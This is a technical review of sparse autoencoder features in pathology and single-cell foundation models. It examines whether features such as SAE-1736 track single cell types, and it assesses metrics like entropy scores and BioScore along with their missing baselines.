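Unit 148 tracks plasma cells best of the 384 dense units. In a straight-line fit, the plasma cell count accounts for about half of the variation in SAE-1736 and a twelfth of the variation in unit 148 (these shares are the squared correlations). The two also differ in how much they respond to other cell types.

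However, quite different kinds of feature can have a correlation of 0.70. Suppose that 10 per cent of patches contain plasma cells, and that we record only whether the cells are present and whether the feature is active. A feature with perfect selectivity but poor coverage, active on 52 per cent of the plasma cell patches and nowhere else, has a correlation of 0.70. So does a feature with perfect coverage but poor selectivity, active on all of the plasma cell patches and on almost as many patches without plasma cells (a precision of 54 per cent). The low correlations with the other four types make it less likely that SAE-1736 responds to one of those instead, but something outside the list could still cause false alarms.

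### Reworking the entropy score

The entropy score is meant to measure purity in one number. It divides each of the five correlations by their sum and takes the entropy of these shares. The row score subtracts this entropy from 1. The published values use base-10 logarithms, so the maximum entropy for five types is log₁₀ 5, or 0.70, not 1.

Side correlations of about 0.066 with each of the other four types reproduce the value for SAE-1736:

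sum of correlations = 0.70 + 4 × 0.066 = 0.964

share of plasma cells = 0.70 / 0.964 = 0.73

share of each other type = 0.066 / 0.964 = 0.07

entropy = −(0.73 log₁₀ 0.73 + 4 × 0.07 log₁₀ 0.07) ≈ 0.42

Raising 10 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of types, which is the number of equally strong types that would have the same entropy. It is 2.6 for SAE-1736 and 4.5 for unit 148. Rescaling the entropy to the row score, where 1 is pure and 0 is fully mixed, gives 0.40 for SAE-1736 and 0.07 for unit 148. By this measure, unit 148 is almost fully mixed, but SAE-1736 is still far from tracking one type.

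That seems to overstate how mixed SAE-1736 is. Its four side correlations each account for less than 1 per cent of its variation, yet together they make up 27 per cent of the sum. If the shares are calculated from squared correlations instead, the effective number for SAE-1736 falls to 1.2. For unit 148 it is about 3, assuming that its four side correlations are equal. The ranking is the same either way, but the squared version supports the word "monosemantic" much better than the published one.

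A more serious weakness is that the score does not depend on the overall strength of the correlations, because dividing by their sum removes it. A unit that correlated at 0.07 with plasma cells and at 0.0066 with each other type would also score 0.42, yet the plasma cell count would account for only half a per cent of its variation, so the unit would be useless as a plasma cell detector. Judging the feature therefore requires its correlation of 0.70 as well as its entropy.

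A weak main correlation also makes a unit look more mixed, even if the unit responds no more strongly to other cell types. Unit 148's correlation with plasma cells is only 0.29, so its entropy would be 0.59 even if it had the same side correlations as SAE-1736, 0.066 each. The weaker correlation with plasma cells would then account for nearly three quarters of the gap between SAE-1736's entropy of 0.42 and unit 148's entropy of 0.65.

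The rest of the gap does point to real mixing. Unit 148's entropy of 0.65 and main correlation of 0.29 require side correlations that average at least 0.105. If a unit responds only to plasma cells, apart from unrelated noise, its correlation with lymphocytes is its correlation with plasma cells times the correlation between the two cell counts. SAE-1736's correlation with lymphocytes is below 0.1, so if it is such a unit, the two counts must correlate at less than 0.14. Unit 148, if it also responded only to plasma cells, would then correlate with lymphocytes at no more than 0.04. The same holds for the other three cell types, so sharing patches with plasma cells is too weak an explanation for unit 148's side correlations, unless the other cells suppress SAE-1736. That could happen if its encoder gives negative weight to directions that represent them.

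### The other four cell types

The match is much weaker for most of the list. These are the best SAE features for each type:

| Cell type | Best correlation | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Macrophages | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The best lymphocyte feature tracks its cell type almost as well as the best plasma cell feature does, and the abstract of the December 2024 version names both types. But the claim that one feature tracks one cell type rests on plasma cells, which are only one of five types. For macrophages, cancer cells and fibroblasts, even the best of the 3,072 features explains less than 15 per cent of the variation. The best fibroblast feature tracks fibroblasts less well than unit 148 tracks plasma cells.

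A correlation as low as 0.21 can come from a feature that barely distinguishes fibroblasts, or from one that responds only to fibroblasts but misses most of them. Suppose half of all patches contain fibroblasts. A feature active on 60 per cent of those patches and 39 per cent of the others has a correlation of 0.21 with fibroblasts and is close to useless for detecting them. But if the SAE has split fibroblasts among ten features, each active on a different tenth of the fibroblast patches and nowhere else, then each feature is perfectly selective and still has a correlation of only 0.23.

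If even the best-matching feature tracks a cell type weakly, the code is therefore not one-to-one, but the features may still be pure. Cancer cells could plausibly be split among several features because they vary so much in appearance, as could any type that occurs in several kinds of tissue. To distinguish splitting from mixing, one could add features one at a time to a classifier for fibroblasts. If ten pure features share the type, the classifier should improve steadily and reach high precision, whereas with a few vague features it would remain poor.

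Plasma cells may also be an unusually easy case, because they look distinctive and most patches contain none. Fibroblasts and cancer cells are much more common in tumours, so the order of the table is roughly what the theory of sparse codes would predict. That prediction was not made in advance, though, and five cell types are too few to test it.

### A natural-image network and earlier layers

Le and colleagues repeated the analysis on DINO, a self-supervised network trained on ordinary photographs, and did not find comparable cell-type features. This is evidence against two simpler explanations of SAE-1736. If the feature merely tracked a general visual property, such as the amount of purple in the patch, DINO should represent that property too. And if any large dictionary were bound to contain a good match for plasma cells by chance, they should have found one in DINO.

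The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, because PLUTO differs from DINO in several ways that could have helped. It was trained on different images, and pathologists' annotations influenced which images were chosen. Its training objective also differs and includes reconstructing hidden parts of images at several scales.

Networks trained on photographs can still have useful information about tissue. Juyal and colleagues compared PLUTO with DINOv2, a later network of the same family, on telling two kinds of lung cancer apart from whole slides. On slides similar to the training ones, DINOv2 had a macro F1 (the average F1 over the classes) of 88.6 per cent and PLUTO had 90.2. On slides from another source, DINOv2 scored 72.1 and PLUTO 86.1. A network can thus do well on a diagnostic task without having a clean feature for each cell type, perhaps because broader cues such as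 tissue architecture are enough when the slides resemble the training ones.

In PLUTO, the cell-type features emerged at layer 10 of 12. Every layer has the same width, so SAEs with the same expansion factor have the same number of candidate features at each depth. The improvement with depth must therefore come from the embeddings. The earlier layers may contain little information about plasma cells, or they may contain it in a form that a weighted sum with a threshold cannot extract. A supervised probe at each layer would distinguish these possibilities, at least for linear information.

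The later layers also became more robust to scanner type, which affects an image's colour and sharpness but not the tissue itself. PLUTO's training slides came from 11 kinds of scanner, so training could have made it less sensitive to these differences. Some hospitals both favour one scanner and treat particular diseases, so a feature that responds to the scanner could correlate with a cell type. The later layers' robustness makes this less of a concern for SAE-1736.

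### Other data and larger dictionaries

The plasma cell result also held on slides from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), another public collection. This is a better test of generality than new patches from TCGA, because CPTAC was apparently new to both the encoder and the SAE. Juyal and colleagues list only TCGA and PathAI's proprietary slides as training sources for PLUTO.

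SAEs trained on different data may learn different features, and a feature found in only one SAE would be poor evidence about PLUTO. Le and colleagues therefore compared features across SAEs and found a close counterpart to the plasma cell feature, SAE-1736, in an SAE trained on other data, with a match of 0.96 out of 1. This makes it unlikely that the feature is an accident of one training set. The match doesn't establish that the feature responds to plasma cells, because a stable feature for something else, such as dense clusters of small cells, would also recur.

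As Le and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, more of its features became very rarely active. Some of these may be selective for a cell type, but a search by correlation can miss them. If plasma cells appear in 10 per cent of patches, a feature that is active on one plasma cell patch in a hundred and nowhere else has a correlation of only 0.09 with plasma cell presence. The search is therefore more likely to find features with broad coverage, and it can't reliably count the features that respond to plasma cells. Besides SAE-1736, there could be several others that each respond to only a small share of plasma cell patches.

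### 3,072 candidates against 384

The main comparison is between the best of 3,072 SAE features and the best of 384 units. Chance alone cannot produce the gap. With 10,000 independent patches, the best of 3,072 features unrelated to plasma cells would correlate with them at about 0.04, and the best of 384 at about 0.03. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the effective number of patches is lower than the actual number. But even with 1,000 independent patches, the chance level for the SAE would be only about 0.12, far below 0.70.

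A large dictionary also has an advantage beyond chance. Each feature is built from an embedding that contains information about plasma cells. A larger dictionary has more directions, and one of them may lie near the plasma cell direction even if sparsity played no part. To address this problem, Vilars and colleagues sort every encoder's features into the same number of groups before comparing encoders.

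If the embedding varied equally in all directions and some weighted sum of the 384 units gave the plasma cell count exactly, the best of 384 random directions would correlate with the count at about 0.16, and the best of 3,072 at about 0.19. By this rough estimate, having eight times as many candidates would add very little. But unit 148 already reaches 0.29, so PLUTO's embedding clearly doesn't fit these assumptions. If a few directions account for most of the variation and plasma cells affect one of them, many random directions will correlate with the plasma cell count to some extent, and the estimate is a poor guide to how well the best would do.

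Three baselines would settle the matter, and Le and colleagues report none of them:

- **Random dictionary:** 3,072 random directions with the same threshold and a similar share of active patches. This would show how much the number of candidates contributes without any training.
- **Principal component analysis:** 384 rotated axes without sparsity. This would show whether better axes are enough, as they partly seem to be in language models.
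- **Linear probe:** a weighted sum of the dense units, fitted to the plasma cell counts. This would show how much linear information the embedding has in total.

The probe would provide a comparison for the 0.70. SAE-1736 is a weighted sum of dense units followed by a threshold, so on the patches used for fitting, the best probe must do at least as well as that sum before the threshold. If a probe reached 0.75, the SAE would have captured nearly all the available information without labels, which would be impressive. If it reached 0.95, much of the plasma cell information would lie outside SAE-1736. If a probe for fibroblasts also scored poorly, the weak fibroblast match would be a limit of the embedding or the labels, not of the SAE.

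In the closest published result, Juyal and colleagues trained small supervised networks on PLUTO's embeddings to recognise nine cell classes, including all five on the PathExplore list. The macro F1 was between 0.76 and 0.79, depending on the embeddings used, so PLUTO's embeddings contain a good deal of information about cell type. However, these networks were nonlinear and classified single cells instead of predicting counts, so their scores cannot be compared with the 0.70.

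The large gap establishes that PLUTO's embedding contains a direction for plasma cells that no dense unit matches, and that an SAE found it without cell labels. This is a weaker claim than that features are generally purer than units. If SAE-1736 is the only feature of its quality, a random selection of 384 features would include it one time in eight, and without it the comparison with the dense units could look quite different.

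### Labels from the same company

The PathExplore counts are model predictions. For PathExplore, Le and colleagues cite *AI powered quantification of nuclear morphology in cancers* (2024), in which Abel, Jain and colleagues trained a network on manual annotations of nuclei and ran it on breast, lung and prostate slides from TCGA. PLUTO's training set also drew on pathologists' annotations that PathAI had collected. The encoder and the source of the labels may therefore share some annotated tissue.

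The version of PathExplore that Le and colleagues used may have been built on PLUTO, since the trade magazine CLP describes a later release as "powered by" PLUTO. If so, the correlation of 0.70 compares two readouts of the same network. It would show that the SAE had recovered a direction that PathExplore also uses, which is interesting but much weaker evidence that the feature tracks actual plasma cells. If the two networks were separate, their agreement is stronger evidence, although both could still make the same error based on the same visual cue.

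Label errors can also lower a correlation. If PathExplore's fibroblast counts correlated at 0.6 with the true counts, even a feature that tracked the true counts perfectly would correlate at only 0.6 with PathExplore's. Fibroblasts are thin and their edges are hard to see, so such errors could explain some of their low correlation. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unknown and may differ between cell types.

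PathAI researchers have checked such counts against pathologists' counts before. In *Human-interpretable image features derived from densely mapped cancer pathology slides*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier set of cell-type models on 250 square frames, each 75 micrometres wide and from a different slide. Five pathologists annotated the same five cell types in every frame, and the researchers compared the models' counts with the median of the pathologists' counts. They also compared each pathologist's counts with the median of the other four to see how much the pathologists disagreed.

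The same design would work for SAE-1736, since the frames are only slightly larger than PLUTO's patches. A few hundred patches would be enough to test whether the correlation stays near 0.70 with human counts. With 250, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.70 would run from about 0.63 to 0.76. The agreement between pathologists would indicate the highest correlation one could reasonably expect.

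### Many cells in one patch

Even perfect cell counts would not fully support the phrase "one feature for one cell type". A patch 56 micrometres across has room for about 30 cells if each is 10 micrometres wide. SAE-1736 has one value for the whole patch, so it tracks how many plasma cells the patch contains without identifying which cells they are. It might also respond to something that only a group of plasma cells produces, such as a broad area of blue-purple cytoplasm.

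A feature can correlate strongly with plasma cell counts and still miss most of the patches that contain plasma cells, because patches with many cells dominate the correlation. In a set of 1,000 patches, for example, 900 might have no plasma cells, 90 might have one each, and 10 might have 20 each. A feature that is equally active in the ten crowded patches and inactive in the rest would correlate with the count at 0.99 but miss 90 of the 100 patches that contain plasma cells.

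Separate results for patches with one, two and many plasma cells would reveal such a pattern. Testing features against single cells would require giving the SAE a more local input. Juyal and colleagues found that PLUTO's summary embedding of an image lacks the detail to classify the cell at its centre. They got a macro F1 of 0.77 by adding the average of four local embeddings, which together cover a central square 8 micrometres wide, about the size of a nucleus. The features of an SAE trained on those local embeddings could be compared with the type of a single cell. A feature that matched plasma cells in this test would come much closer to representing them than one that follows their number in a patch.

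## Tests with gene expression and pathologists as the reference

The cell counts behind SAE-1736 came from a model that uses the same images as PLUTO, so the two could share errors. Three studies from 2026 reduce this problem by comparing sparse features with RNA measured in the same tissue or with pathologists' judgement. They find some features that follow a single cell type, though usually with moderate accuracy, and others that look mixed only because of the categories used.

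### Cell types mapped by their RNA

Vilars and colleagues' benchmark, BioScore, uses 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, each with an H&E image and a Xenium map of RNA positions. The researchers divided the sections into a total of 112,056 patches, each 120 micrometres wide, and tested eight pathology models and three models trained on ordinary images.

The reference for each of the 52 cell types is a map of its marker genes. For every patch, the number of RNA copies of each marker is divided by the number expected from how common the marker is and how much RNA the patch yielded. The score is the average base-2 logarithm of these ratios, with negative averages set to zero. If all three markers of a cell type are at twice their expected level, the score is 1. Averaging the logarithms prevents one stray gene from making a cell type appear present. If one marker is at eight times its expected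 level and the other two are at half of theirs, the score is only (3 − 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

For each image model, the researchers trained an SAE with eight times as many features as dense units and an average of 64 active features per patch. The dictionaries ranged from 6,144 to 20,480 features, so the researchers sorted each dictionary's features into 3,000 groups with similar decoder columns. A group's value in a patch is the group's share of the patch's total activation.

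BioScore therefore scores groups of features rather than single features, but grouping has little effect on the scores. Without it, the average over the 11 models is 0.319 instead of 0.315, and no model's score changes by more than 0.008.

### Correlation minus impurity

BioScore starts from the correlation ρ between a group and a cell type's map, leaving out patches where both are zero. This makes high values harder to reach than with an ordinary correlation, such as SAE-1736's 0.70. Suppose plasma cells are present in 100 of 1,000 patches, and a group is active on 70 of those and on 30 others, with each signal equally strong wherever it appears. The correlation is 0.67 over all 1,000 patches but −0.30 over the 130 where at least one is present. A clearly positive ρ usually means that the group is stronger where the cell type's RNA is stronger.

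A group can still have a high ρ because it follows several cell types that share a location. The impurity term U measures this with the rule used for unit 148 in the previous section: a pure group's correlation with another type is its correlation with its own type times the correlation between the two maps. Anything above that product is excess. For a cell type s and another type t:

excess(t) = ρ(group, t) − ρ(s, t) × ρ(group, s), or 0 if this is negative

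U = square root of the average squared excess over the other types

Q = ρ(group, s) − 3U

Here is an invented group that correlates at 0.50 with plasma cells, on a list with only three other types:

| Other type | Correlation with the plasma cell map | Predicted for a pure group | Actual correlation with the group | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cells | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Macrophages | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
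| Smooth muscle | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

U is √(0.24²/3), or 0.14, so Q is 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08. If a second group had a lower ρ of 0.45 but no excess, its Q would be 0.45, and BioScore would match plasma cells to that group instead.

Some groups in the published results are much purer than others. In a pathology model called Virchow, the group matched to the hormone-producing islet cells of the pancreas has a ρ of 0.71 and a Q of 0.69, so it is almost pure. The group matched to one kind of stem-like cancer cell has a ρ of 0.57 but a Q of only 0.21. Four other stem-like cancer cell types on the list share marker genes with that cell type, and the group probably tracks some of them too.

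The penalty is weaker for a group that mixes just two types, because U averages over the whole list. With 51 other types instead of three, the invented group's excess of 0.24 for B cells would lower Q by only 0.10. BioScore would rank this group above a pure one whose ρ was 0.39.

Noise in the RNA map has the opposite effect and can make a pure group look impure. Suppose the true amount of plasma cells correlates at 0.7 with the map, 0.8 with a pure group, and 0.5 with B cells. The group then correlates with B cells at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. But the formula uses the noisy map, so it predicts only (0.7 × 0.5) × (0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.20. It counts the other half of the correlation as impurity, although the group responds only to plasma cells.

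With the impurity term, the 52 cell types are matched to 46 to 51 distinct groups, compared with 34 to 43 when the matching uses correlation alone. Vilars and colleagues gave the term a weight of 3 because the number of distinct groups levels off there. The increase shows that separate groups exist for most types, but part of it results from the term itself, which penalises groups that several types would otherwise share. The increase also doesn't measure how well each group tracks its type.

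### Which cell types have a matching group

A model's BioScore is its average Q, weighted so that the 31 immune types do not dominate. The pathology models score 0.299 to 0.371 and the natural-image models 0.214 to 0.232. All 24 pairings of a pathology model with a natural-image model differ significantly, so training on tissue helps.

The averages hide large differences between cell types. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a supervised probe, which predicts each map from the whole embedding and is tested on sections left out of its training. The table gives average correlations within each family of models:

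| Cell type | Group, pathology models | Group, natural-image models | Probe, pathology models | Probe, natural-image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic islet cells | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Antibody-secreting plasma cells | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| T cells | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| B cells | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Fat cells | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Mast cells | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
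| CD56+ NK cells | 0.04 | 0.07 | not tested | not tested |

Plasma cells again have a recognisable match in the pathology models, this time against a reference that does not come from the image. The best match, at 0.59, is in the UNI model. The natural-image models do much worse, as Le and colleagues found with DINO.

The abstract of *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* describes the features for plasma cells and lymphocytes as unique to the pathology model. The BioScore results for T cells and B cells do not fit that earlier finding, because natural-image models have groups that follow these cells about as well as those of pathology models do. This is possibly because T cells and B cells form dense, dark areas in lymph nodes and tonsils, which a network can detect as a texture without having learned anything about tissue. A match with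 a cell type's map therefore does not prove that the feature responds to the cells themselves.

Mast cells and CD56+ NK cells (natural killer cells, a kind of lymphocyte) have no useful match in any model. The probe also does poorly on mast cells, so the SAE is unlikely to be the main problem there. The embedding may contain little information about mast cells, or their markers may be too scarce on the three sections where they were measured.

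BioScore picks the best of 3,000 groups and scores it on the same patches, which inflates the result. But if this alone could produce a correlation of 0.5, it should have done so for mast cells too, and their correlation was low.

Even the good matches are moderate. The pathology models' average ρ exceeds 0.6 for only three of the 52 types: T cells, ovarian carcinoma cells and a type of brain tumour cell. Matches can also depend on the training run. In the pathology model CHIEF, the score for islet cells ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across five SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. Vilars and colleagues suspect that a feature dedicated to islet cells emerges in only some of the runs.

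### How much a single group misses

The probe covers only 27 of the 52 types, because the others don't have a clear signal on at least two sections. On those 27, average correlations across models range from 0.21 to 0.37 for the matched groups and from 0.33 to 0.54 for the probe. Probes usually beat single SAE features in language models too.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two methods are tested differently. BioScore leaves out patches where both the group and the cell type are zero, while the probe's correlation covers all patches, which favours the probe. But the probe is tested on new sections, while the groups are chosen and scored on the same ones, which favours the groups.

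For islet cells, Virchow's group of SAE features reaches 0.71 and its probe only 0.29. Yet a weighted sum of dense units must be able to come close to any single SAE feature, apart from the feature's threshold. The probe evidently failed to carry over from its training sections to the new ones, so its score isn't an upper limit on the information in the embedding.

T cells are the clearest case where the best group misses information in the embedding. The pathology models' probes average 0.88 on held-out sections, so the embedding tracks T cells closely, but the best group averages 0.61. The remaining information could be in other groups that each cover some T cells, as splitting would predict, or in weaker activations that the SAE sets to zero.

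### The same test without a sparse autoencoder

BioScore's appendix includes a comparison with dense units. Vilars and colleagues first scored the raw units, but the results mostly depended on the width of the embedding, because wider embeddings offer more candidates. To give every model the same number of candidates, they kept the 768 principal components with the most variation and split each into its positive and negative parts, giving 1,536 candidates per model.

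The scores fell to between 0.054 and 0.206, so the best model without an SAE scored below the worst model with one. This principal component baseline, which was missing for SAE-1736, shows that better axes alone do not explain the SAE's advantage.

The number of candidates doesn't explain the gap either. The principal components average 0.14 over the 11 models, with 1,536 component halves as candidates, while the SAEs average 0.276 with only 1,000 groups. A random dictionary with the same sparsity would be a further check, because principal components are both dense and untrained for this purpose.

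For some cell types, the SAE groups score lower than the pathology models' own components. For CD56+ NK cells, the components have an average Q of 0.11 and the SAE groups 0.02. For mast cells, the averages are 0.07 and 0.02. All of these scores are poor, but they suggest that an SAE can lose some of the little information an embedding contains about a rare cell type. This is plausible because rare cells contribute little to the reconstruction error.

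### Smaller patches

When Vilars and colleagues repeated the test with smaller patches, 60 micrometres wide, the best BioScore fell from 0.371 to 0.311 with SAEs trained at that magnification. In theory, smaller patches should favour features for single cell types, because they hold fewer types at once.

The fall was largest for large structures, averaging 0.19 for fat cells and 0.15 for smooth muscle. This makes sense because a single fat cell can fill most of a 60-micrometre patch. Results for antibody-secreting plasma cells improved in seven of the eight pathology models, though by no more than 0.07. Results for CD56+ NK cells improved by an average of 0.07 across all 11 models.

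The result for plasma cells fits the theory, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of cell types per patch. A patch with a quarter of the area also yields fewer RNA copies, which makes the reference noisier, and most of the models were trained on images at the lower magnification.

### When the list makes a feature look mixed

BioScore uses a list of types fixed in advance, whereas pathologists can judge whether the patches that activate a feature have anything at all in common. In *Histoscope*, Mirza Nasir Hossain and colleagues used both approaches on an SAE for UNI, trained on images of colorectal tissue. The published model files, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, list 49,152 features for 1,024 dense units, with 250 features active per patch.

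Software labelled each feature monosemantic or polysemantic by how well the feature singled out one diagnostic class, measured by AUPRC. Two pathologists then judged panels for the features without seeing these labels. They agreed with all 50 monosemantic labels, but they also judged 32 of the 38 features labelled polysemantic to be monosemantic, mostly because the feature followed one morphology that occurs in several diagnostic classes.

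Suppose, for example, that a feature responds only to goblet cells, the mucus-producing cells of the bowel lining, and that its active patches are spread equally over healthy tissue and two kinds of polyp. A test based on diagnoses would class the feature as mixed, because its precision for any one diagnosis is only 33 per cent, even though it would be perfectly selective on a list of cell types. Most of those 32 features, then, were classed as mixed because of the list of categories used.

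The same problem could affect BioScore. Vilars and colleagues merged marker sets whose maps correlated at 0.6 or more. A threshold of 0.2 would have produced 24 clusters, and 0.8 would have produced 93. The published list includes several kinds of stem-like cancer cells, so a group that tracks these cells in general counts as impure, but it could count as pure on a shorter list.

The pathologists judged 82 per cent of all panels monosemantic. That must include more than the 88 panels described, since 50 plus 32 out of 88 would be 93 per cent. A total of 100 panels would fit if none of the other 12 were judged monosemantic, but the abstract does not give the total. It also doesn't report how often the two raters agreed. It gives no ratings of dense units, so the 82 per cent can't show how much purer the sparse features are than the units they came from.

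The raters' label "monosemantic" does not mean that a feature tracks one cell type. They accepted any single morphology, which can include several cell types, as in a gland surrounded by inflamed tissue. Having a person look for something in common among a set of patches may also produce a match more easily than testing the patches against a fixed list.

### Turning up one feature

Another weakness of top examples is that they also show whatever tends to appear alongside the thing a feature tracks. If plasma cells usually sit among lymphocytes, a plasma cell feature and a lymphocyte feature may have similar top patches. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues addressed this in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026) by changing one feature and looking at the result.

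Their method, PICASSO, trains an SAE on embeddings from Virchow2, a newer version of Virchow. The training set had more than 120 million patches from slides of 32 cancer types. The dictionary has 40,960 features, of which about 10,000 are active on more than 0.1 per cent of patches. Thirty active features per patch were enough to explain over 80 per cent of the variance in the embeddings.

A second network, Emb2Img, generates a realistic tissue image from an embedding. The researchers raised one feature's activation in steps while holding the others fixed, rebuilt the embedding with the SAE's decoder, and generated an image at each step. As they raised a feature they had labelled "lymphocyte", the images showed more and more lymphocytes. Two pathologists used these image sequences to refine the labels they had first assigned from top examples.

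The sequences can separate features whose top examples look alike. Two features influenced a model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene that guides the treatment of lung cancer. The top examples of both showed tumour cells bulging into the openings of glands. When the researchers turned up the first feature, the images gained tumour glands and the surrounding connective tissue. Turning up the second mainly changed the cells lining the glands.

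However, the test covers only the SAE's decoder. Raising a feature by hand adds its decoder column to the embedding and bypasses the encoder, which determines when the feature is active on real patches. A lymphocyte feature that missed half of all lymphocyte patches would still produce convincing images, as would an "immune cell" feature that had lost plasma cells through absorption. The sequences therefore show what a feature adds to the embedding, but not its selectivity or coverage.

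The image generator is another source of error because it learned from real tissue and may add cells that usually accompany the feature, even if the decoder column does not represent them. At high activations, the embedding may be unlike that of any real patch. The pathologists already had a label in mind when they viewed the sequences, whereas the raters in *Histoscope* worked blind. Kim and colleagues say that the pathologists confirmed the features as recognisable, but they give examples rather than a pass rate.

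Their experiment on tissue folds is stronger evidence of separation, because it measures an effect on a classifier. They trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds appeared with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds appeared with tumours. The classifier found only 61 per cent of the tumours, but 95 per cent after the researchers set five fold features to zero. If those features had also carried much of the information about tumours, removing them would have made the classifier worse.

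### Features that remain mixed or divided

PICASSO's own test also showed one feature mixing two cell types. This feature was the second most influential for a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. The patches that activate it most contain both lymphocytes and tumour cells, and both became more common in the generated images as the researchers increased its activation.

In gene data from similar tissue, the feature's activation correlated strongly with MS4A1, a standard B cell marker, and also with S100A7 and C2orf72, two candidate markers of metastatic breast cancer. This evidence is more exploratory than BioScore's, because Kim and colleagues searched many genes for the strongest correlations, while Vilars and colleagues took their marker lists from earlier publications. But together with the images, the correlations make it likely that the feature really mixes cell types.

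Sparsity can favour such a feature when cell types share tissue. PICASSO uses TopK instead of an L1 penalty, so a merged feature uses one fewer of the 30 places available in each patch. The feature may also represent something real, such as the border between a tumour and the lymph node around it. A pathologist would then find it meaningful, but it still wouldn't track one cell type.

Lymphocytes also illustrate the opposite problem, where several features correspond to one cell type. To simulate a treatment that adds lymphocytes to a tumour, Kim and colleagues looked for all the features that represent them. They fitted a sparse classifier to labels from a lymphocyte detector and checked the selected features with generated images. Several features passed (the paper gives the number as ten in one place and five in another), and some of these may be good lymphocyte features.

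Supervision does not necessarily remove this division. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an SAE on prostate tissue and then adjusted it to match pathologists' outlines of growth patterns of glands and tumours, which are larger structures than cells. The training discouraged using many features for one pattern, but six patterns still ended up with 5 to 24 features each.

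The six sets have 89 entries in total but only 69 different features, so some features belong to the sets for more than one pattern. Zafeiriou and colleagues attribute much of this overlap to growth patterns that occur together in the pathologists' drawings. Removing the sets for a given tumour grade still eliminated 49 to 98 per cent of a grading network's predictions of that grade, more than removing random features with similar activity did.

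### Sparse and dense codes with the same dictionary

An SAE both learns a new dictionary and uses only a few of its entries for each patch. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of using only a few entries. Instead of training an SAE, they use a fixed dictionary of 989 pathology terms, each with a direction in the embedding of a model that matches images with text. "Dense" here means that every term gets a score for every patch.

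The researchers used these scores to explain how slide classifiers tell diagnoses apart. A language model turned each set of scores into a written description and another judged it against a description checked by pathologists. The judge's scores correlated at 0.87 with an expert's. The results are averages over 11 diagnostic classes:

| How terms are scored | F1 of the description |
|---|---|
| Random terms | 0.09 |
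| Dense: similarity to every term | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms per patch | 0.31 |
| Sparse: about 25 terms that together rebuild the patch's embedding | 0.47 |
| Sparse, applied once to the whole slide's embedding | 0.50 |

The dense scores did not do significantly better than random terms. Keeping only the 25 highest scores gave more than half of the improvement from 0.11 to 0.47. The rest came from making the terms compete to rebuild the embedding.

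Suppose the directions for "lymphocyte" and "plasma cell" have a dot product of 0.8. A patch whose embedding points exactly along "lymphocyte" scores 1 for that term and 0.8 for "plasma cell", although it contains no plasma cells. Both terms could easily be among the top 25. In a sparse code, the terms compete, so the code rebuilds the patch from "lymphocyte" alone and gives "plasma cell" a weight of zero.

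Competition between terms can make a sparse code miss one of two cell types in a patch. If the embedding lies halfway between the two terms' directions, either term alone can rebuild it with a squared error of only 0.1, so a code limited to a few terms may keep one and drop the other. Lazard and colleagues saw a trade-off of this kind. Their sparse code described whole classes better than the dense scores did, but it was less accurate for each individual term when they scored single terms on representative patches.

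## Models in which each input is one cell

A one-to-one match between features and cell types is hard to test on patches of tissue because each patch contains several cell types. Models of single-cell RNA data avoid this problem because each input is one cell with a single type label. If a feature is active on both plasma cells and T cells, neighbouring cells cannot be the reason.

This is also the ideal case for a sparsity penalty, so if features still mix types here, shared tissue is not the reason.

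### One label, many active features

If features matched a flat list of cell types one to one, each cell would have exactly one active feature. Real SAEs have far more, with an average of about 186 per cell in Schuster's bone-marrow SAE. Most of these features must therefore track something other than a single labelled cell type, such as a subtype, a technical difference between samples or a gene programme.

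A gene programme is a set of genes that a cell switches on together for one task, such as dividing or fighting a virus. A cell has one type but runs many programmes at once, and different types share many of them. An input from a single cell therefore still mixes several programmes, and the SAE has to represent these as well as the cell type.

### A simulation with known causes

Schuster simulated cells from 100 programmes, 40 cell types and 20,000 genes to find out what SAEs recover. Each cell starts with a random activity for every programme. The simulation then adds one of three technical shifts, switches some programmes off according to the cell's type, and sums the programmes that act on each gene to get its count.

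Each programme is on in each cell type with probability 0.3, so it is on in about 12 of the 40 types. A feature that followed one programme perfectly would be active in all of those types, so recovering the causes in these data is a different goal from finding one feature per type.

Schuster trained an autoencoder to compress the genes into 150 numbers, then compared SAE features with three standard ways of choosing new axes: principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and singular value decomposition (SVD). The table gives the strongest correlation with each kind of variable:

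| Variable | PCA | ICA | SVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme activity after the cell type's switches | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Programme activity after the technical shift only | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Original programme activity | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| The cell type's switches | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.54 |
| The technical shift | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The SAE did best at recovering the activity that directly determines the gene counts, almost perfectly with large dictionaries, and worst at recovering the original activity. Some of that loss is unavoidable because a programme that is switched off doesn't affect the gene counts, but ICA still reached 0.50 on the original activity, compared with 0.19 for the SAE.

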